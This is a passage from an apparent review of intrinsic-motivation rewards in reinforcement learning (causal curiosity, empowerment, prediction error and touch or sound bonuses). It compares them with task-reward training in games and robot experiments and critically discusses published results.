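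One network assigns the current state of the world to one of a fixed number of situations, such as "locked" and "unlocked". For each situation $u$, another network estimates the probability $\hat M_u[i,j]$ that variable $i$ affects variable $j$. The curiosity reward is the total uncertainty about these links:

$$R = \sum_{i,j} H\big(\hat M_u[i,j]\big).$$

The entropy $H$ is 1 bit for a link with probability 0.5 and 0.08 bits for one with probability 0.99. If the agent is nearly sure that pushing opens an unlocked door but has no idea what pushing does to a locked one, it earns more reward by experimenting with the locked door. The agent sets a variable to a chosen value, compares the result with what it would expect without the intervention, and adjusts the probability of the link. Random events should stop attracting the agent under this reward. Once it is confident that a button has no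 effect on a flickering lamp, that link adds almost nothing to the reward, even if the lamp remains unpredictable.

In the main test, ten objects each had one of five colours, and changing one object's colour changed the colours of others. Which objects affected which depended on whether a particular object was red. After 150,000 training steps, the researchers corrupted the colours of two, four or six objects and measured how often each model predicted the next state correctly. The "fork" and "chain" versions differ in the pattern of links that applies when that particular object is red. FCDL is an earlier method that also learns several causal graphs but doesn't use curiosity to choose interventions.

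| Version and corrupted objects | Meta-causal agent (%) | FCDL (%) | Plain neural network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork, 2 | 63.2 | 57.8 | 31.1 |
| Fork, 4 | 50.5 | 49.3 | 30.4 |
| Fork, 6 | 50.0 | 47.7 | 32.4 |
| Chain, 2 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 28.7 |
| Chain, 4 | 49.8 | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| Chain, 6 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 24.2 |

Both causal methods beat the plain network by a wide margin, which is good evidence for learning separate graphs for separate situations. The evidence for the curiosity reward is much weaker. The new agent leads FCDL by 1 to 5 points, while its results varied by 4 to 14 points over eight runs. Zhao and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their agent, but they describe one of these differently in the text and in the results, so it is hard to tell how much the curiosity reward contributed.

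In a second environment, a simulated robot arm had to deal with a ball and a box that attracted each other only if both were red. The new agent earned an average task reward of 3.19, compared with 2.77 for FCDL and 2.10 for the plain network.

The agent had two large advantages over an arm with a camera. It received a list of the relevant variables, and it could set them directly, for example by changing a colour. The second advantage matters because, according to a theorem in the paper, the direction of every link can be identified if, for each link, some intervention sets exactly one of the two variables it connects. An arm that can't paint a box or hollow it out can't do this for the link between colour and hollowness. The researchers acknowledge that some states may be impossible to reach and that real interventions take time and money.

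### Rewarding control

Empowerment doesn't require a causal graph. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005 as a measure of how much control an agent has over what it senses. If $A$ is the agent's action and $S'$ is what it senses afterwards, its empowerment is

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A) = \max_{p(a)} \big[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \big].$$

$H(S')$ measures how varied the outcomes are, and $H(S' \mid A)$ measures how much of that variety remains once the action is known. The difference is the variety the agent controls. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions, so the result describes what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

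Suppose one button always plays a high note and another always plays a low note. An agent that presses them equally often produces 1 bit of variety, and the choice of button explains all of it, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If both buttons play a random note, the variety is still 1 bit but the choice of button explains none of it, and empowerment is 0. Prediction error gives the opposite ranking:

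| What the buttons do | Empowerment (bits) | Prediction error after long practice (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Each plays its own note | 1 | 0 |
| Each plays its own note 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Both play a random note | 0 | 1 |
| Both play the same note | 0 | 0 |

In each row, the two numbers add up to the total variety of the notes. Empowerment is the part the buttons determine, and prediction error is the part left to chance. An agent rewarded for empowerment therefore gets no reward for watching the noisy television. But empowerment stays at 1 bit for the two reliable buttons even after the agent has learned everything about them, so the agent has no reason to leave them.

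An empowerment reward may also fail to get the agent to explore. The agent has to calculate its empowerment from a model of what its actions do. Before it has pressed either button, the model may predict the same mixture of notes for both. The agent would then estimate its empowerment as 0, and the reward would give it no incentive to press the buttons and find out.

Calculating empowerment from recordings can go wrong in the same way as predicting effects from them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that watches a dealer put random cards on a table and waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone could work out all ten movements from the pile. The movements and the pile share 10 bits of information, but the robot has controlled nothing. If it had chosen its movements without looking at the cards, the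 movements and the pile would share no information.

Some related measures are more sensitive to noise. In *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that methods based on causal graphs require strong prior knowledge, and instead measure how varied the next state is when the agent acts at random. This works well for finding crossroads in a maze, where the variety comes mostly from the agent's own choices. But it amounts to using $H(S')$ without subtracting $H(S' \mid A)$, so two random buttons would score as high as two reliable ones.

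*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) proposed a measure of when and what an agent can influence, also based on shared information. An arm at a table would have no influence on the box while its gripper is out of reach, and more when the gripper is near the box. Rewarding this influence could direct the arm towards objects even without a touch sensor.

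### Is control the same as causal knowledge?

Yiu, Allen and colleagues make the most ambitious case for empowerment in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). If a causal relation is one that lets somebody change an effect by changing its cause, then an agent that looks for actions with varied but predictable results is looking for causal relations. They conclude that learning an accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that increasing empowerment leads to a more accurate causal model.

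Causal knowledge and control are connected, but an agent can gain one without the other. An agent that discovers that two buttons are random improves its causal model without gaining any control. A robot arm can become very good at moving a red box without learning whether the box's colour is related to its being hollow. Yiu and colleagues acknowledge that real actions differ from ideal interventions, and that there is still no formal link between the two theories.

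Their evidence comes from two studies of people. In the first, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn a star into another star. One machine always produced the same size. Another produced a large, medium or small star depending on which slot the original star went into. The last produced random sizes. Every machine was then given an extra slot, and the participants had to make new things, such as an extra small star.

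For the extra small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the right slot on the machine they could control. The researchers calculated that guessing would give 33%. Only 20% of the children and 5% of the adults used the random machine. In the second study, 66 children and 60 adults used machines in which either size or brightness depended on the slot and the other varied at random. About 46% of the children and 63% of the adults found the slot for an extra large star, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

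These results show that even young children can tell controllable variety from random variety. They don't show that people seek control for its own sake, because somebody who wants an extra small star has an ordinary practical reason to choose the controllable machine. A better test was to ask which machine the participants would keep:

| Purpose | Children choosing the controllable, varied machine (%) | Adults (%) |
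|---|---|---|
| To work and make new things | 49 | 75 |
| To play | 31 | 59 |

For a robot, exploring without a task is more like play than work. When choosing a machine for play, the children split about evenly among the three. Adults still preferred control, but less strongly than for work.

Research on infants gives more direct support. Yiu and colleagues describe classic experiments in which three-month-olds had a ribbon tied from one foot to a mobile. The infants varied their kicks and watched how the mobile moved. In related studies, infants kept turning their heads to set off a mobile or lights even when they barely looked at the result, and they smiled when they caused the effect but not when it happened without them.

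### Which explorers learn the rule?

People might choose a controllable machine even if control doesn't help them learn causes. In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025), Dai and Gopnik tested whether it does by comparing how adults explored with what they learned. They measured how varied and informative each person's actions were, and how much empowerment the actions offered.

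In the first experiment, about 40 adults had up to ten minutes to combine pairs of coloured objects in a virtual pot. Some combinations produced a new object according to a hidden rule. All three measures helped predict which combinations people tried, but only empowerment predicted how well they later answered twelve questions about new combinations. The odds of a correct answer were 1.41 times as high for each additional standard deviation of empowerment, which for a typical participant means about 81% correct instead of 75%.

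In the second, more structured experiment, another 40 adults played 18 games with a detector that responded to certain features of an object, such as its colour or shape. The detector went off 80% of the time for the right combination and 20% of the time otherwise. Here both information gain and empowerment predicted whether people identified the right features, with the odds rising by factors of 1.66 and 2.10 respectively. Variety for its own sake did not predict learning in either experiment.

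The second result is stronger. In the first experiment, the three measures together only marginally improved the prediction of test scores (p = 0.084). "Information gain" was also a count of how rarely someone had tried an action in the first experiment, but the actual reduction in uncertainty about the rule in the second. So the first experiment may show only that novelty is a poor substitute for information. Both studies are also correlational, so learning may have led to empowerment as well as the reverse. People who already understood part of the rule would have found it easier to choose actions that gave them control.

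What people find interesting seems to follow a different measure. Martinez, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, asked 1,800 adults to rate simulated videos of falling, rolling and colliding objects, with 150 videos for each of eight types of scene. The researchers trained a physics model on similar scenes and calculated several curiosity rewards for each video.

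Prediction error matched the ratings best, with a correlation of 0.36. Adding the number of collisions improved the match more than adding any other feature. This is some encouragement for designers who use sound and touch to direct robots towards collisions. But ratings from separate groups of people agreed with a correlation of about 0.94, so prediction error left most of the pattern unexplained. The study also couldn't test empowerment, because participants only watched videos and took no actions. And an interesting video doesn't necessarily teach the viewer anything.

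### Ice, lava and a changing model

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared three rewards in artificial agents. The rewards were for novelty (rarely visited states), information gain and empowerment. The agents moved around a grid with walls, lava that ended the attempt, and patches of ice where movements had random results.

The first agent used a simple table that treated every position and direction as a separate state. Over 10,000 steps, the version seeking information explored the most but often died, because it kept trying to predict the ice and slid into the lava. The version seeking empowerment never died, but it also never left its starting state. This is the problem of getting started, since a table with no entries for a place can't show that the place offers control. Adding the two rewards together worked better than using either alone. The agent explored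 most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control what happened there.

The second agent was based on DreamerV3 and had to learn its own description of the world from images, which changed how the rewards worked. The version rewarded for novelty encountered the least variety of all, because its description of familiar places kept shifting as the model trained. Those places counted as new, so it could collect the reward without going anywhere. A novelty reward therefore depends on how well the model recognises where it has been.

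The empowerment agent did only slightly better with a learned model than with a table. It explored its starting room but failed to get through the narrow exit.

Mantiuk and colleagues measured information gain by how far an observation changed the model's beliefs, as in the curiosity reward of the language-learning robots in Okinawa. Every random result changes those beliefs, and so earns a reward, even when the model has nothing left to learn. Repeated rolls of a die had the same effect under Azar and colleagues' reward. In a grid with randomly moving walls, the agent fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal.

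The researchers first trained the agents on intrinsic reward alone in four kinds of grid, then tested what they had learned by giving them a task in new layouts. Novelty and information gain prepared the agents best for predictable grids, while empowerment prepared them best for random ones. Combining information gain with empowerment generally worked at least as well as either alone, though it helped these agents less than it helped the agent with the table. The grids were small and had no objects to handle, and we can't tell from a good score on the task whether the model had captured any causal structure.

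### What each reward needs in advance

The causal rewards come closer to the designers' goal, but they also leave less for the agent to discover:

| Reward | What the designer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Sensors and a forward model | Random outcomes keep earning reward |
| Causal curiosity | Many objects with fixed differences, resets and a two-group model | The number of experiments doubles with each property |
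| Uncertainty about causal links | A list of variables and a way to set them | A robot can't set most variables |
| Empowerment | A good enough model of what actions do | The agent stays where it already has control |

For a robot that starts with only a camera and a few sensors, prediction error or ensemble disagreement is still the practical choice for early exploration. Empowerment becomes useful once the robot has a model, and the results on ice and lava support adding it to curiosity rather than using it instead. If a designer already knows which variables matter and can set them, rewarding uncertainty about causal links is the most direct way to learn the structure, though much of the problem has then been solved for the robot.

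Causal curiosity may be the easiest of these to combine with sound. None of the experiments above used sound or touch in the reward, but CAVER, the robot that taps household objects, already strikes every object with nearly the same force. It could group the recordings and look for the strike that separates the groups most clearly. The two white mugs would then fall into different groups, even if they looked alike. The robot would have to tap each mug several times to check that the difference wasn't due to chance, which would take a few minutes at 53 seconds per tap.

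## How do these agents compare with agents trained on task reward?

An engineer who only wants the arm to lift the box can reward lifting directly. Curiosity is worth adding only if it achieves something this task reward doesn't. Researchers have tested this in three kinds of experiment, which answer different questions.

Some experiments compare an agent trained only on an intrinsic reward with one trained only on the task reward, to test whether curiosity can replace the task reward. Others add the intrinsic reward to the task reward, to test whether curiosity helps an agent find task rewards it would otherwise miss. Others let an agent play before it trains on a task and compare it with an agent that starts the task from scratch, to test whether the play has a lasting benefit. The same intrinsic reward can do well in one kind of experiment and badly in another. For example, a robot arm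 that plays with everything on the table may rarely lift the box, yet learn to lift it quickly once lifting is rewarded.

### Curiosity instead of a task reward

Keller and colleagues made the broadest comparison of curiosity alone with task reward alone. They tested their 24 intrinsic rewards in agents based on the world model DreamerV3, and gave each agent two policies. The exploring policy acted in the environment and trained only on the intrinsic reward. The task policy practised entirely inside the world model, where a separate network estimated how many points each imagined step would earn. That network learned from the true task scores recorded in the agent's experience, so the agents did receive some information about the task, but the scores did not affect how they explored or what their world models learned.

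The researchers compared the task policies with reference agents that had trained on the task reward from the start. After one million steps of exploration, many of the intrinsic rewards led to an average of 100% of the reference score on 25 control tasks, such as making a simulated two-legged body walk. That average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the tasks, so a reward could have failed on about six of the 25 and still reached 100%.

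In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best intrinsic reward reached only 51% of the reference score after five million steps. Many of the entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions. Keller and colleagues attribute the gap to the way achievements in the game build on one another, as when an agent must collect materials before it can make a pickaxe. The game awards points for each step, but an agent that explores without them can spend a long time on surprises that don't help it reach the next achievement. An agent learning to control a walking body, by contrast, encounters the physics it will need for running in almost every stumble.

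The agents in the 25 control tasks received readings of their own bodies, while those in Craftax received images. That difference probably doesn't explain the gap, because curious agents controlling the two-legged body also did well when they received images.

In 2018, Burda and colleagues found that some of their curious Atari agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. They suspect this is because game designers guide players through a series of new experiences and award points along the way. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and earns points for each brick the ball destroys. Each missing brick makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict. Losing the last life restores the full wall, which the agent's model already predicts well. A curious agent therefore has a reason to hit bricks and stay alive, and it collects points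 as a by-product. In other games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could score less than agents that acted at random, either because exploration had little to do with points or because the agents explored badly.

Robot tasks aren't usually set up to reward curiosity in this way, so the results there depend more on the task. In *Touch-based Curiosity for Sparse-Reward Tasks*, Rajeswar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021) recorded how often a robot arm reached a goal while it was still exploring out of curiosity, with no task reward. It opened a door by at least 30 degrees in 67% of attempts and pushed an object to its target in 40%. But it lifted an object by five centimetres in only 6% of attempts, compared with 89% after training on that task. An arm trained only on the task reward often couldn't do any of the three. Curiosity alone can therefore work better than a task reward that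 the arm almost never receives, but it is a poor substitute for one that the arm receives regularly.

### From standing to running

An agent trained on one task may learn little that helps with another. Keller and colleagues tested this by training one agent to make the two-legged body stand, while others explored freely in the same environment for one million steps. The researchers then used each agent's world model to train new policies for standing, walking and running, again without further practice in the environment. They measured the gain from free exploration as

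$$G = 100 \times \frac{J_{\text{curious}} - J_{\text{stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}} .$$

Here $J_{\text{curious}}$ is the score of a policy trained in the curious agent's model, $J_{\text{stand}}$ is the score of one trained in the standing agent's model, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the score of an agent trained directly on the task. For running, $J_{\text{task}}$ was about 553. If $J_{\text{curious}}$ were 400 and $J_{\text{stand}}$ were 200, the gain would be 36. The curious agent's model would then be much better for running than the standing agent's, although 400 is still well below 553.

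Curiosity rewards gave larger gains in walking and running than entropy or competency rewards. The best models built by free exploration matched or nearly matched those of agents trained on the task, with both images and body readings. Competency rewards did much worse with images. Once the standing agent can stand, it has no reason to do anything else, so its recordings presumably contain few examples of fast leg swings or recoveries from a stumble, which would explain its weakness.

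A similar test with a simulated Franka arm in a kitchen had less consistent results. The agents explored in a setting meant for moving a kettle, and the researchers then tested them on other tasks there. With Random Network Distillation, the arm succeeded at the microwave task every time. It never opened a hinged cabinet with any intrinsic reward, and it succeeded at the stove burner task with only one, in 20% of attempts. The researchers caution that they ran some of the methods with different versions of their software, so the exact ranking isn't reliable.

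These experiments all test curiosity in general. Each agent received either images or readings of its own body, and none was rewarded for errors in predicting one sense from another. Keller and colleagues leave touch to future work. Their results show that an agent can build a useful world model without a task reward, but they can't show whether sound or touch would improve it.

### Adding curiosity to the game score

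For an agent that already receives a task reward, curiosity should matter most where points are rare. Gan and colleagues tested this with their sound reward on five Atari games that are hard to explore: Venture, Solaris, Private Eye, Pitfall! and Gravitar. They compared agents trained on the game score alone, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with agents trained by the same algorithm on both the score and the sound reward. The agents with the sound reward estimated future points and future sound rewards separately, then combined the estimates. After four million steps, they scored four times as many points as the score-only agents in Venture and almost 30 times as many in Private Eye.

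These figures compare each agent's highest score in any one game, not its average. The highest score is a reasonable measure of how far an agent can get, but it doesn't show how reliably the agent gets there. Suppose one agent earns 100 points in every game, while another earns 3,000 points in one game out of a hundred and nothing in the rest. The second agent's highest score is 30 times the first's, but its average is 30 points, less than a third of the first's.

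The comparison also can't separate the effect of sound from that of adding any exploration bonus, because the other group had no bonus. The sounds may also have marked achievements, as in the earlier test on 20 games.

Results for bonuses based on vision alone suggest that the large ratios need caution. Burda and colleagues also added curiosity to the score in several hard games, with three runs of 100 million frames per method. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, did the same with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and several other bonuses, using a more advanced learning algorithm called Rainbow and five runs per method. The table gives average scores, which for the second study are those after 50 million frames:

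| Study and game | Game score only | With vision-only curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues, Venture | 0 | 416 |
| Burda and colleagues, Private Eye | 5,020 | 3,037 |
| Ali Taïga and colleagues, Venture | 1,460 | 1,443 |
| Ali Taïga and colleagues, Private Eye | 128 | 12,156 |

In Private Eye, vision-only curiosity multiplied the score by 95 in one study and reduced it by 40% in the other. In Venture, it raised the score from zero to 416 for one learning algorithm and made no difference for a better one. The 416 is less reliable than it looks, because Burda and colleagues report a standard error of 416, which is only possible if one of the three runs scored about 1,250 and the other two scored zero. A gain of four times in Venture, or 30 times in Private Eye, is therefore well within what a bonus without sound can produce.

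Ali Taïga and colleagues compared the bonuses with epsilon-greedy, a very simple strategy in which the agent occasionally takes a random action, and found little benefit overall. After 200 million frames, most of the bonuses clearly helped in Montezuma's Revenge. They had no visible advantage in the other six hard games, which include all five that Gan and colleagues used, and epsilon-greedy did best in Gravitar. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses hurt about as much as they helped. Training for a billion frames didn't change this.

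One reason may be that Rainbow replays surprising experiences more often than ordinary ones. An agent that reaches a rare reward once can learn from that moment many times, without a bonus that sends it back. Ali Taïga and colleagues also criticize earlier comparisons for changing several things at once. For example, Random Network Distillation's best-known results in Montezuma's Revenge took almost two billion frames, while an older bonus had used 100 million. Their study suggests that PPO without a bonus was a weak baseline, and that a fair test would add sound to a learning algorithm that already explores these games well. It doesn't refute the result from *Noisy Agents*, though, because it didn't include sound.

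### Touch as an input and touch as a reward

Iten and colleagues started from a stronger baseline in the second part of their more recent robot study. They used TACEX to improve $\pi_0$, a policy that could already perform many tasks. $\pi_0$ is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had learned from demonstrations that contained no touch readings.

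The researchers left this model unchanged and trained a small network to steer it. To produce a movement, $\pi_0$ starts with random numbers and gradually refines them, so different starting numbers lead to different movements. The small network learned to choose the starting numbers. This makes exploration much easier than for an untrained arm, because the robot chooses among movements that resemble human demonstrations instead of all possible joint movements.

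The robot practised eight simulated tasks from the LIBERO-90 collection that all require contact with objects, containers or moving parts. It earned a task reward only for success. Most tasks had a budget of 500,000 steps, and the researchers trained each version ten times from different random starting points. In the basic version, the steering network received images and joint readings, and it trained on the task reward alone. The TACEX versions added touch readings and a reward for ensemble disagreement.

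TACEX improved on the basic version in several tasks, and the best versions usually included disagreement about touch. But in tasks where $\pi_0$ already explored enough, the bonus helped less and sometimes distracted the robot. In the Atari results, bonuses likewise added little to Rainbow, which could find the points without them.

In the main comparison, the TACEX versions had an extra sensor as well as an extra reward. A robot that can feel whether it is holding a bottle might do better even without a curiosity reward. Iten and colleagues therefore varied the two separately in one task, putting ketchup in a tray. Touch readings helped the steering network even when the reward didn't involve touch, and adding a curiosity reward helped further. Among robots with both, those whose curiosity reward included disagreement about touch did better than those whose curiosity reward covered only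 other signals.

This is the clearest evidence so far that a touch reward helps for reasons beyond the extra sensor. It comes from a single task, but a wider test on five of the eight tasks supports it. That test compared six bonuses, three of which included touch. The bonus for touch and vision together had the highest average final success rate in all five tasks. If the six bonuses were equally good and the tasks were independent, the same bonus would come first in all five only about once in 1,300 tries. The tasks are not fully independent, though, since three of them involve putting ketchup, soup or butter in a tray. Some bonuses without touch also came close in several tasks.

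Iten and colleagues also tested simpler uses of touch in the same five tasks. One version rewarded the total force on the robot's fingers. Another rewarded disagreement about that total instead of about the full force map. Both did worse than combining vision with the full map, so the location of the pressure seems to matter as well as the amount.

### Free play before the task

Curiosity about touch and sound has helped in experiments where an arm played before it trained on a task. In MiniTouch, Rajeswar and colleagues found that arms with touch curiosity did better than an arm trained from scratch in every task, and that longer play usually helped. Iten and colleagues report that a policy trained only on recordings of curious play may pick up and place an object better than one trained directly on the task reward. In *Impact Makes a Sound and Sound Makes an Impact*, arms that had played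 with sound learned to push cubes faster than an arm that had not played, even though they no longer received sound.

It is less clear whether the arms in MiniTouch received force readings during the task. Rajeswar and colleagues write in their main text that the policy received only images, but their appendix lists force readings among its inputs. If the appendix is right, part of the advantage over vision-only curiosity could come from the force sensor, unless the other arms received the same readings.

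Free play also gives an agent more experience. An arm that explored for 200,000 steps with sound and then practised pushing for 30,000 had almost eight times as much experience as one that only practised pushing. Its faster learning shows that the play was useful, but 200,000 more steps of pushing practice might have helped as much or more. Rajeswar and colleagues describe training every method for one million steps, with free play as the first phase, which suggests a fairer comparison in which play counts towards the total.

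Keller and colleagues give enough figures to calculate when the extra experience is worthwhile. After free exploration, they kept each agent's world model and recordings but replaced its task policy with an untrained one, so that no useful behaviour could carry over. The agent then practised the task while its world model continued to learn.

In Craftax, the best result came from a reward called Never Give Up. It multiplies two kinds of novelty: how much a situation differs from others the agent has met recently, and how unfamiliar it is relative to everything the agent has met since training began. After 500,000 steps of practice, an agent that had first explored freely with this reward scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as much practice.

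This ratio leaves out the five million steps of free exploration. With them, the curious agent needed 5.5 million steps, considerably more than 3.11 million. If the task is all that matters, starting with the task is cheaper. The balance changes if the same exploration can serve several tasks. For $n$ tasks that all benefit as much as this one, free exploration saves steps when

$$5 + 0.5\,n < 3.11\,n ,$$

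which is true from two tasks upward. With ten tasks, the totals would be 10 million and 31.1 million steps. The calculation is optimistic, because real tasks would not all benefit equally, but it shows why researchers who want a robot to learn many things may accept a long period of play. It also assumes that steps of play and steps of practice cost the same. On a real robot, practice may be more expensive if somebody has to judge each attempt.

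The choice of intrinsic reward still matters. Keller and colleagues averaged the gains from free exploration over nine combinations of environments, senses and types of world model, and expressed them as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on the task:

| Reward during free exploration | Average gain over starting from scratch (%) |
|---|---|
| Never Give Up | 23.8 |
| Random Network Distillation | 20.1 |
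| Ensemble disagreement | 19.8 |
| Plain prediction error | 17.7 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 12.8 |
| A version of APT | −1.7 |

APT is an entropy reward that is higher when a situation is far from its nearest neighbours in the agent's memory. On average, agents that explored with this version of APT learned the later tasks slightly worse than agents with no free exploration. Plain prediction error did better than the more elaborate Intrinsic Curiosity Module. So extra experience doesn't always help an agent, and the reward that produces useful experience can be simple.

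### What a score leaves out

Burda and colleagues call the game score "just a proxy" for exploration, and some of their own observations show how it can mislead.

Even the end of a game can give an agent information about the score. Suppose a curiosity reward averages 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. Playing on is then worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$. If the program treats death as the end of all reward, dying is worth 0. The agent will learn to survive, regardless of what it is curious about, and survival brings points in many games. In Breakout, an agent can get a high score when its only reward is one point for every step it stays alive. Burda and colleagues therefore treated death as an ordinary event, after which the agent's future rewards continued from the start of the next game. Their agents still tended to avoid dying, but because it sent them back to the beginning of the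 game, which was familiar and earned little reward.

A low score can be just as misleading, because it can hide a skill the agent has learned. In Pong, a curious agent kept the ball in play for longer and longer even though its score stopped rising. It got better at hitting the ball but had no reason to get it past its opponent.

A score in a new task comes closer to measuring what an agent has learned, especially when the agent has to start with a new policy. But the score still depends on the policy as well as the world model. Keller and colleagues found this when they varied how long the task policy practised inside a fixed world model before acting in the real environment. With images of the two-legged body, more practice improved both the policy's first score and its later learning. In Craftax, increasing the practice from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the first score but made later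 learning worse. After 500,000 updates, the first score was no better and later learning was much worse.

The researchers suggest that the Craftax model was accurate in familiar situations but poor at predicting the steps needed for further progress. A policy trained for a long time in such a model becomes very good at what the model already covers, and may be slow to try anything else. The same kind of world model can therefore seem better or worse depending on how long the policy trained and when the researchers measured the policy's score. Testing the model's predictions directly, as in the test on altered objects proposed earlier, would avoid this problem.
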